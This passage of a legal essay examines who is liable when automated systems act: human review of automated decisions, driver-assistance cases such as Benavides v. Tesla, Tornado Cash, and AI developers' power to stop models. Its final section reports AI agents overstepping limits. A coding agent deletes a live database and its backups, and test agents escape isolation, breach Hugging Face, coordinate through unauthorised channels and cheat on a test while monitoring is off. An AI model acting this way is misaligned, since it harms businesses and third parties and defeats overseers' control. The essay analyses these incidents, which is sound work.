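*Dun & Bradstreet* would apply once a court had found the closure solely automated. The seller could then ask what led to the closure, and the answer could weaken the marketplace's argument about human review. If the marketplace can produce only the agent's log and nothing from the employee, that suggests she contributed nothing to the decision.

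*Pintarich* concerns public officials, so suppose instead that she works in a tax office and the agent drafts letters. One letter waives A$5,000 of interest by mistake, and she approves it in nine seconds. If she missed the waiver, then on the majority's view she never decided to grant it, and the taxpayer may have to pay. Kerr would hold the office to the waiver. If she read the sentence and agreed with it, even the majority would probably find a decision, since they asked whether the officer had reached a conclusion, not how long it took. A European court might still find nine seconds too short for a meaningful review.

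The marketplace could let routine actions through without approval and have its employee review only the closures. If reading the file and hearing the seller takes ten minutes per closure, the 20 closures from an hour of the agent's work would take three hours and 20 minutes to review, so the marketplace would need more than three reviewers to keep up.

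## Who is driving an automated vehicle

Under European data protection law, a reviewer who approves decisions without looking at them may not count as having made them. In traffic law, by contrast, someone who stops paying attention to a partly automated car usually remains its driver, and the inattention may itself be an offence. Traffic law treats control largely as a duty, so a court can find that a person was driving even if she was not steering.

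### From supervising driver to passenger

Carmakers and regulators sort automated driving features into six levels defined by the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). China's national standard uses a very similar scale.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver or briefly steps in, for example by braking in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Drive and supervise the system |
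| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watch the road constantly and correct the system |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and stops safely if it cannot continue | Nothing while the system drives |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The "certain conditions" are a feature's operational design domain, the kinds of road, speed and weather it was built for. The level describes how the maker intends people to use a feature and is a poor guide to how well the feature drives. A Level 2 system may go for hours without a mistake, but its driver still has to watch it the whole time, while a passenger in a Level 4 taxi can read a book.

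### Asleep in the passenger seat

In February 2026 China's Supreme People's Court published a guiding case about a Level 2 car. Lower courts are to refer to it in similar cases, according to The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology*. The state television reporter 冀 (2026) sets out the facts in *醉酒后自己睡觉 让辅助驾驶“自动”开车 司机构成危险驾驶罪!*.

Shortly after midnight on September 13, 2025, a man whom the court calls Wang drove home drunk in Hangzhou. At 1:15 a.m. he drove out again, switched on the car's assisted driving system, set a destination and moved to the passenger seat to sleep. The system normally alerts the driver to take over if his hands leave the wheel for more than two minutes. If he ignores the alert, the car slows down and the system switches itself off. Wang had fitted an illegal device that imitated hands on the wheel. At 1:37 the car stopped near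 its destination and blocked the road, and passers-by called the police. Wang had earlier passed a test in the car's software, so he knew he must not use the system after drinking.

The trial court convicted him of dangerous driving and sentenced him to a month and a half in detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan (about $580). It divided the journey into two stages. In the first, Wang steered by hand, and nobody disputed that he was the driver. In the second, the system did the driving, but the court held that Wang was still the driver because a Level 2 system needs a driver's supervision. Leaving the driver's seat breached his duties as a driver but did not end them.

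Wang had already driven drunk by hand, so the court could have convicted him on the first stage alone. But the Supreme People's Court chose the case for its reasoning about the second stage. By that reasoning, someone who switched the system on while sober and then got drunk in the passenger seat would also be driving drunk.

Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that drivers keep "full responsibility" for safe driving when they use assisted-driving systems. Nobody had accused the carmaker in the case, so it does not show that a maker could never share the blame for a crash. Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) says that people remain primarily responsible until cars are fully autonomous. That is too broad, because the court's reasoning depends on the system needing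 constant supervision.

### Benavides v. Tesla

George McGee also stopped watching a Level 2 car, but a Florida jury held its manufacturer partly responsible for the crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts that the two sides mostly agreed on before trial.

On April 25, 2019, McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered the car within its lane and controlled its speed, which it capped at 45 mph on that road. McGee pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 mph, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not warn him about them or brake. It ran through a junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides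 Leon died and Dillon Angulo survived with serious injuries.

McGee admitted that it was his job to drive safely and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. If he had been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance the car covered in eleven seconds at that speed. About a minute before the crash, the screen had also displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

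Other facts counted against Tesla. Its owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on two-lane country roads like this one. In three months the system had given McGee 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

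Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. Judge Beth Bloom disagreed, partly because McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, but let the jury decide whether Tesla had designed Autopilot defectively and whether it had failed to warn drivers properly. One alleged defect was that drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not designed to work (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*).

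In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who was not a defendant, 67% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists damages of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate.

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states want the judges to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on the sums above, that cut would leave about $128 million in punitive damages. No ruling on the appeal has appeared.

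### Control in two places

The jury had to decide whether the car was defective and how to divide the fault. Nobody asked it who was in control, and juries do not explain their verdicts. But the evidence fits the view that McGee and Tesla each controlled different things.

McGee controlled the car in the last seconds, when he could have looked up and braked. Tesla had already decided where drivers could use Autopilot, how it responded to inattention and how easily a driver could restart it after a strikeout. The 45 mph cap applied only away from highways and limited-access roads, so the car could apparently detect the type of road. Tesla could have used the same information to disable Autopilot on roads where the cap applied.

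The jury's percentages add up to 100 because they divide one loss, but control does not have to add up that way. If Tesla had blocked Autopilot on that road, McGee's control over his brakes would have been the same.

Tesla's best argument is that Autopilot may not have caused the crash. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator, and that he might have dropped his phone and crashed anyway. Other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The plaintiffs answered that McGee took his eyes off the road because he trusted the system too much, much as the radiologists in the mammogram study did. McGee's testimony supports this, since he said he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Neither account can be proved, because we can't know what McGee would have done that evening with ordinary cruise control.

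A group of business organisations raises a different objection on appeal. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), its brief opposes a legal duty to fit cars with features that are not standard in the industry. This is a somewhat persuasive argument against requiring a new kind of driver monitoring, but a weaker one against requiring a company to enforce the limits in its own manual.

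The driver's actions can also make shared blame less likely. McGee pressed the accelerator no more than 20% of the way down, and Autopilot stayed on to some degree. In a later crash in Texas, a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. US safety investigators found that the driver had pressed the pedal all the way down and "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Their findings do not decide liability, but a jury would find it harder to blame a system that the driver had completely overridden.

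### When nobody in the car is the driver

In 2015 Google asked the US road safety agency, NHTSA, how the federal vehicle standards applied to a car it was developing without a steering wheel or pedals. The standards define the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control. NHTSA (2016) replied that no occupant of Google's car could drive it, so the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", which was the self-driving system.

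Ten years later, the Ninth Circuit read "whoever" in the anti-hacking act as excluding Perplexity's shopping assistant. The two readings do not conflict, because the agency was interpreting technical standards for manufacturers and did not make the system a legal person or hold it liable.

The answer was of limited use to Google. The braking standard required a foot control, and the agency could not waive that requirement in a letter, even though the self-driving system had no use for one. Another standard required warning lights to be visible to the driver, but the agency had no test for whether a light was visible to a computer. The agency also limited its answers to the design Google had described and reserved the right to change them.

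The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a new legal status, the "user-in-charge". A person in a car has this status if the government has authorised the car and its self-driving feature, the feature is on, and she is in a position to take control but is not controlling the car. With some exceptions, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven.

According to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*, a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for the driving instead. If a vehicle needs no user-in-charge, as with a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must oversee it. Parliament passed the act in 2024, but these provisions did not take effect immediately. Carrilho reports on the website Net Zero Compare that the government is aiming for full implementation in 2027.

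The act would not have helped Wang. The government would not authorise a Level 2 system as self-driving, since it needs constant supervision. Even in an authorised car, a man asleep in the passenger seat is not in a position to take control. The protection also covers only how the car is driven, so it would probably not excuse being drunk.

California allows driverless taxis but long had no way to ticket them. Since July 1, 2026, police officers have been able to send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous. A manufacturer that fails to do so may lose its permit, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

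The notice is weaker than a ticket. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the rules set no penalty for it, whereas a person who gets a ticket pays a fine and can eventually lose their licence. The same regulations do let the DMV take stronger action, such as cutting a company's fleet or restricting where and when its cars may operate. California therefore treats the manufacturer as responsible for the driving but has not decided the penalty for each violation.

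China may adopt a similar division. Under a 2026 draft of its traffic law, the ordinary rules would apply to cars that only assist the driver, according to Newly Possible's unofficial *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions*. If a car broke traffic rules while driving itself, its manufacturer or importer would have to deal with the violation, unless it proved that the violation was unrelated to the automated driving function.

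### Limits, warnings and advertising

Most of these cases depend on whether a person had a duty to supervise the car, as Wang and McGee did and the passengers in Google's car did not. The duty comes from the kind of system and the law that applies to it, so how well the car was driving matters little. Wang had the duty even though his car apparently took him most of the way without hitting anything.

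The maker's stated limits are evidence of what the driver should have known and what the maker knew. They counted against Wang, who had passed a test on them, and against Tesla, which had identified unsuitable roads and let drivers use Autopilot there anyway. The UK act would remove much of this ambiguity. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each authorisation must specify how people switch the feature on and off, and the locations and circumstances for which the government has approved it.

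The importance of warning time depends on the level of automation. Autopilot disengaged with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before McGee's crash, when the car was roughly 150 feet from the Tahoe, which was too late for a distracted person to do much. But a Level 2 driver should already be watching, so Tesla could argue that the alert was an extra safeguard. When a person is allowed to look away, the duty to act begins with the warning, and a warning that comes too late creates no duty. In 2021 a Pony.ai test car in California crashed within 2.5 seconds of its self-driving system shutting down. The regulator acted against the company, withdrawing its permit.

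Advertising affects how much the maker may have to pay, but it has not led courts to treat a supervising driver as a passenger. Before McGee bought his car, a Tesla commercial claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it, though he had probably watched videos on Tesla's website or elsewhere online, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

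In a California case about a driver who died when his Tesla hit a fire engine, Judge Vince Chhabria called the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a fraud claim go ahead. Tesla settled in September 2026, before a jury could consider the claim, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that the Ninth Circuit broke up a class action by buyers over Tesla's self-driving claims. Lawmakers have treated such advertising as a separate wrong. The UK act makes it an offence to market driver assistance misleadingly as self-driving, and in August 2025 China banned carmakers from using ambiguous terms such as "advanced smart driving".

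### Comparing cars with software agents

Traffic rules can define in advance who the driver is because somebody has decided what each automated driving feature is for. No regulator approves AI agents for particular websites or sums of money. A developer can set limits in its terms of service, but the same agent may book a flight, edit a customer database and order chargers within an hour.

The driving levels don't apply to AI agents either. Researchers have proposed several autonomy scales for agents, but no law attaches duties to them. At least under the British and Californian rules, a company is responsible for how a Level 4 car drives. Staufer and colleagues gave Perplexity's Comet a high autonomy rating, but that doesn't make Perplexity responsible for anything.

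Individual facts from the car cases are more useful. Suppose an office manager's agent asks for approval before every purchase, and she installs a script that clicks "approve" so that the agent can work overnight. The script is very similar to Wang's device, and a court would probably treat the approvals as hers. But the Chinese court could rely on a law that requires drivers to supervise their cars. No general law requires people to supervise software, so someone who wanted to hold the manager responsible would need a contract or proof that she failed to take reasonable care.

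Suppose instead that she uses the agent as the developer supplied it. The terms restrict it to orders under $500 and require users to check each one, but the developer advertises that it shops while you sleep. The developer's logs show that she approved each of her last 23 orders within a second. The agent then finds a charger for $7,500, displays a prompt for two seconds and buys it. Nearly everything that counted against Tesla has a counterpart here, and a spending limit is much easier to enforce than a limit on where a driving system can be used.

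Benavides and Angulo, however, were bystanders who suffered physical injuries, while the manager lost money. Most US states do not let a buyer use product liability law to recover money lost on a bad purchase, so she would have to rely mainly on her contract, which the developer wrote. A neighbour whose office burned down because the agent had ordered an unsafe charger would be in a better position to use *Benavides*.

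If the developer sells the agent for unattended use, the manager is more like a passenger in a driverless taxi, who chooses the destination but is not the driver. Yet in Amazon's case, the user's request helped make her the visitor to the website. The two results are compatible if choosing a destination and driving there are separate acts. A passenger who directs a taxi onto a private estate may be trespassing, while the company is responsible if the taxi runs a red light on the way. Similarly, the manager could be responsible for sending an agent to a shop that had banned her, and the developer for how the agent behaves there.

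This division is less clear for agents than for taxis. The user may have left the choice of shop to the agent. The agent's steps along the way can also bind her, for instance when it accepts a shop's terms, whereas a taxi's lane changes do not commit its passenger to anything.

California's rules on remote staff suggest how courts might treat people who help an agent when it gets stuck. The rules distinguish a remote driver, who does some or all of the driving in real time, from a remote assistant, who only gives the car information or a revised goal and lets it work out how to proceed. Both must hold a driving licence and be able to immobilise the car. A developer's employee who takes over the browser and clicks "buy" is like a remote driver, and one who tells the agent to try another shop is like a remote assistant.

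## Who can change or stop the system

California requires that the remote staff of driverless cars be able to stop them. No general law requires software companies to keep that power over their products, and some developers give it up on purpose. Courts have mostly dealt with this in disputes over cryptocurrency programs, which follow fixed rules and contain no AI.

### Code that nobody could switch off

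Tornado Cash is a set of programs that hides where cryptocurrency came from. It runs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Anyone can read the ledger, so a person who learns which account is yours can follow your payments.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, explains how the programs make payments hard to trace. A user sends, say, 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) to a program that pools deposits of that size, and receives a password. If the user later supplies the password, the program pays 100 ether to a different account. When thousands of people use the pool, an observer can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. The program runs automatically, and no operator handles the money.

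Some of these programs, called smart contracts, have an operator who can change them, while others are permanently fixed. Tornado Cash's developers could at first update the pools, but in 2020 they gave up that power in what they called a "trusted setup ceremony", with more than 1,100 participants. Afterward, nobody could alter or remove at least twenty of the programs, including the pools.

In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. This barred Americans from using the programs. Six users sued, including a man who had donated to Ukraine through Tornado Cash because he feared that Russian hackers would target him.

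The Fifth Circuit ruled for the users in November 2024. The main sanctions law, passed in 1977, lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The judges reasoned as follows:

1. The law does not define property, but in ordinary use the word means something a person can own.
2. Owning a thing involves at least some control over it, including the power to keep others from using it.
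3. Nobody can change or remove the pools, or keep anyone from using them. Even with the sanctions in force, the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.
4. So the pools are not property, and the Treasury had no power to block them.

The Treasury also relied on its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and that users of the pools had no other party to contract with. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer on its owner's behalf, but an owner can restock or unplug a vending machine, and nobody could unplug the pools. The judges also concluded that the pools were not services, because a service involves human effort and the code was only a tool.

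Both sides had asked for a ruling without a trial, so the judges took the technical facts from the written record. The most doubtful part of the opinion is its step from a lack of control to a lack of ownership. A company still owns a satellite that has stopped responding to commands, because it keeps its legal rights and nobody else may take the satellite. The ruling is easier to defend on the narrower ground that the developers had given up both control and ownership, since they could not stop anyone from using the pools and had published the code for everybody.

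The judges did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that the Treasury could sanction, or whether it had an interest in the pools. They acknowledged that leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions law has real drawbacks, but left it to Congress to change the law. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* notes that many groups running blockchain services keep some control over them, and that the court's reasoning would not seem to protect those groups.

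### Token holders who could pause trading

Ooki DAO was one such group. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) describes the facts alleged against it. A company called bZeroX ran software on Ethereum that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. It held "Administrator Keys", which let it update the code, pause trading and direct the money in the system.

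In August 2021 bZeroX handed control of its software to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members run software by voting with digital tokens. The software went on taking bets and collecting fees. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator for derivatives trading, alleged that the founders expected the change to put the software beyond regulators' reach.

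The CFTC sued the DAO for running an unregistered trading platform. The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which includes associations, and Judge William Orrick held that the DAO was an association. Its members could do by voting what bZeroX had done with its keys. Orrick imposed a penalty of $643,542, barred further violations and ordered the removal of the website, which he thought might be the only way to make the ban effective.

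Tornado Cash also had token holders, but they could vote only on new projects and optional features. This limit explains much of why the two cases had different outcomes. The wording of the laws also matters, since the judges in *Van Loon* had to decide whether code was property, while Orrick had to decide whether a group of people legally counted as a person.

The Ooki case is weaker evidence about control than *Van Loon*. The DAO never appeared in court, so Judge Orrick assumed that the CFTC's allegations were true, and he refused to adopt the agency's proposed findings of fact. Industry groups that he allowed to file arguments disputed that voting by token holders amounted to running the platform. He replied that he had already decided in an earlier order that the holders controlled the keys. The judgment did not make any individual member personally liable, according to Blockworks' *Ooki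 DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*.

### What Tornado Cash's founders still ran

Two months before the Fifth Circuit's ruling, Judge Katherine Polk Failla in New York had considered Tornado Cash in a criminal case. Prosecutors had charged one of its founders, Roman Storm, with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Storm asked her to dismiss the case, arguing in part that nobody can transmit money without controlling it, and that he had no control over the money in the pools.

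The prosecutors answered that Congress could have written such a requirement into the statute but had not, according to Protos' *Judge rules crypto protocols can be money transmitters without control*. Failla agreed. She also rejected the idea that they were pursuing Storm "merely for writing code", according to Blockworks' *Judge denies motion to dismiss case against Tornado Cash founder*. CoinDesk (2024) reports that she pointed to allegations that a venture capital fund had financed Tornado Cash in exchange for future profits, and to two features outside the pools: the project's tokens and its "relayers", middlemen who pay a user's network fees so that the fees don't reveal the user's identity.

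Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* criticises this reasoning. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, had filed a brief supporting Storm. It says 2019 Treasury guidance had led developers to believe that control of customers' money was what counted, and it asks what counts if control does not.

That is a fair complaint about a charge of failing to register with the Treasury, since a developer needs to know in advance whether the duty applies. But prosecutors dropped that charge before trial, as Steptoe's *DOJ trims charges in Tornado Cash case* explains. The rest of the money transmitting charge concerned moving money the defendant knew came from crime. Coin Center itself accepts that this part does not depend on the unclear regulations.

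In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. According to prosecutors, the founders built Tornado Cash's core features, paid for infrastructure, promoted the service and took out more than $12 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*). They say Storm kept going after the FBI had publicly linked one large theft to North Korean hackers, although he knew the stolen money was passing through the service.

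The jury gave no reasons, so nobody can tell how much each of these facts mattered. But the verdict is compatible with *Van Loon*. Although nobody could stop the pools in 2022, the founders could still stop paying for the infrastructure around them. When a sanctions law depends on property, the court examines the code, while a criminal charge depends on what a person did and knew.

### Where an AI model runs

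A language model is too large to run on Ethereum in practice, so every AI agent depends on a computer that somebody can switch off. Who can switch it off depends on how the developer supplies the model.

| How the developer supplies the model | Who can stop it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own servers | The developer, for every user at once | The developer |
| On a customer's closed system | The customer | The developer, through updates the customer accepts |
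| As files that anyone can download | Whoever runs each copy | Anyone with a copy, for that copy only |

Most commercial agents use a model on the developer's servers, so the developer can presumably stop an agent by cutting off the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Output also stops if the system itself fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, lists the company's other safeguards. The 35-second limit applies to research jobs, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), so it doesn't establish how fast OpenAI could stop an agent that is shopping for a customer.

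The 35 seconds also start only when someone decides to stop the job. Suppose a developer's update on Monday night makes its purchasing agent order 300 chargers whenever an office asks for three. The first complaint arrives at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, but the developer leaves the agent running until 5 p.m. because stopping it would annoy other customers. An office that received 300 chargers at 8 a.m. would have to argue that the developer tested the update badly. An office whose agent placed the order at 3 p.m. has an easier case, because the developer knew about the fault by then and chose not to stop the agent.

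The power to stop an agent does not by itself make someone responsible. The office's bank could have blocked the payment and the shop could have refused the order, but neither had a duty to supervise the agent. The developer is in a different position because it built the agent, caused the fault and knew about it.

In Anthropic's 2026 litigation with the US defence department, the two sides disputed whether a developer can reach a model on a customer's system. The department said it feared that Anthropic could disable its model, Claude, or alter its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic replied in a court filing that it had no such access to a model the military was already running, and could supply updates only with the government's approval. These were the parties' positions, not court findings. If Anthropic's description is right, the developer in such an arrangement controls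 what it delivers, and the customer decides whether to keep using it.

### Models that the developer cannot recall

Some developers publish a model's numerical weights for anyone to download. The developer can release a better version and ask people to delete the old one, but it can't make them do so. Anyone with a copy can also train it further, which may remove safeguards the developer built in.

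Once a model has been downloaded, its developer cannot stop that copy, just as Tornado Cash's developers could not stop its pools. But nobody else could stop the pools either, whereas each copy of a model runs on equipment that a person or company owns or rents. That person or company can switch the copy off and keep others from using it, so *Van Loon* seems unlikely to put it beyond the reach of a sanctions law. If an office runs a downloaded agent that keeps ordering 300 chargers, the office can stop it.

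The developer's loss of control matters most when the person running the copy is a criminal or cannot be found. An injured person will then want to sue the developer, and the developer will say that it could not have prevented the injury.

### Does the test reward giving up control?

A court that relied only on the power to stop a system would treat a careful developer worse than a careless one. A company that monitors its agent and can halt it would be responsible for whatever it failed to halt, while a company that published the same model and kept no control over it would not. According to Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink*, *Van Loon* explicitly distinguishes fixed programs from upgradeable ones, which gives cryptocurrency developers a reason to choose fixed ones.

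The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and other products put on the market after December 9, 2026, normally lets a manufacturer escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after release. The manufacturer cannot do so if the defect comes from an update, or from a missing safety update, that was within its control.

The best reply is that releasing a system can itself be the wrongful act. Someone who lets a loaded cart go at the top of a hill can't defend himself by saying that he couldn't stop it at the bottom. Product liability already works like this in part, because a manufacturer remains liable for a defective charger after selling it. California's AB 316 would also keep a developer from blaming the model's autonomy.

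Orrick's ruling gives the reply some support. One reason he expected further violations, and therefore granted a permanent ban, was that bZeroX had transferred the software to the DAO, apparently to avoid regulation. But bZeroX had passed its power to other people, whereas Tornado Cash's developers had destroyed theirs, and the Fifth Circuit did not consider whether destroying it was wrong.

A claimant will find it harder to blame a developer for publishing a model than for failing to use a stop button. The claimant has to show what the developer knew or should have known at the time of publication, and often that it should have expected a stranger to misuse the model. The developer can also point to the benefits of publishing, which lets outside researchers examine the model and lets users keep it running without depending on one company.

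A US developer might also argue that publishing weights is speech. Storm made this argument about code, and Failla answered that using software to further a money laundering scheme was far from the expressive coding that the First Amendment protects. Coin Center objects that she relied on a 2001 precedent that later courts have abandoned. She gave her reasons orally, in a conference call, and another court would not have to follow them. Her answer would also be weaker against a developer who published a general-purpose model and had no part in any scheme.

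Legislators could address the objection more directly by requiring developers to keep the power to stop their systems. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026. A strict duty of this kind would be hard to reconcile with downloadable weights, because developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

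Without such a law, much depends on what the developer's own tests showed. Suppose a purchasing agent got the quantity wrong in one test order out of 50, and the developer published its weights without disclosing the fault. An office that downloads the agent and loses money to the same fault a year later has a reasonable argument that the developer should have fixed it or warned users before publishing. The developer could not rebut that argument by showing that it cannot repair the office's copy.

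## When an agent does what nobody asked for

In most of the cases so far, somebody wanted roughly what the system did. Boonen had typed in the price at which B2C2's program traded, and Comet's users had told it to shop. In 2026, agents also caused harm through actions that no user had requested and no developer had intended. The two best-documented incidents have first-hand accounts, one from a company that lost its data and one from the developer whose models did the damage.

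### A deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it by sending a single command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and that PocketOS eventually got the data back.

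Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that it was doing a routine task but had access to live systems, not just a test environment. PocketOS set the task and let the agent run where it could do damage, Cursor's maker built the agent on Anthropic's model, and Railway's system carried out a command that also wiped the backups. Crane blames "systemic failures", which is fair but incomplete, and he has a reason to emphasize the suppliers' part.

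The "confession" in his title is an explanation that the agent generated when he asked for one. A court should give it little weight. A person's admission counts as evidence because they know what they did and are speaking against their own interest, but a model faces no penalty for confessing and may generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The log of commands is much better evidence of what the agent did.

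No lawsuit over the deletion has become public. PocketOS's own claims would depend largely on its contracts with its suppliers. A car rental firm that lost two days of bookings would most naturally sue PocketOS, which chose to use the agent.

### An attack during a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test asks an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that it had run the test in an isolated environment, without the filters that stop its public products from pursuing high-risk hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The agents still got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they took test solutions from the production database.

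OpenAI published a fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents exchanged findings through unauthorised channels and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as cheating on the test, but it did not raise the agents' scores, since most of them already had the answer that the scoring required.

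OpenAI's staff had told the agents to attack software, but not Hugging Face's. They had also set some tasks that may have had no solution. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Some agents described the attack in their reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", and a few declined to take part. That reasoning is good evidence that the attack went beyond the assignment. It does not show that any person knew about the attack, because OpenAI was not running its software for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests.

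People had seen earlier signs, however. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent had reached the internet without permission, and in early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff closed the gaps they found, and testing resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know the significance of the team's discovery in May.

OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In its researchers' tests, running models with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI made these estimates in hindsight, but a claimant will find them useful because they suggest that ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal.

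### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

A group of state attorneys general, including Iowa's Attorney General (2026), wrote to OpenAI on August 4. Alabama's Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena later that month. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first lawsuit on September 29. It seeks a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, but not damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

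LASST relies on California's anti-hacking statute, which Amazon also used against Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in that case helps LASST on one point. The court sided with Perplexity because the user's computer had contacted Amazon, whereas OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's systems for OpenAI's purposes, with no customer who could be considered the visitor.

Proving that anyone at OpenAI had the necessary knowledge is harder. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face and that employees or officers caused this "with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". A program's knowledge probably will not count if only a person can break the law. Wilful blindness usually means that someone strongly suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it. The May warning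 is the best evidence of this, but if the information never reached the people in charge, that sounds more like carelessness.

The federal anti-hacking act raises the same difficulty because it requires intent. Mishcon de Reya notes in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* that the act would ordinarily prohibit such conduct by a human, but no individual operator directed it. The firm also sees a possible gap in British law, where the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be an offence. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue* that Anthropic has disclosed unauthorised access by its models to three organisations' systems, also during cybersecurity tests.

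California's own lawsuit, filed on November 16, avoids most of this because the state does not have to prove that anyone wanted an attack. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading people about its testing. The state seeks an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major lab faces. That may be a fair complaint about the state's priorities, but it is a risky argument in court because labs can foresee a problem they all face.

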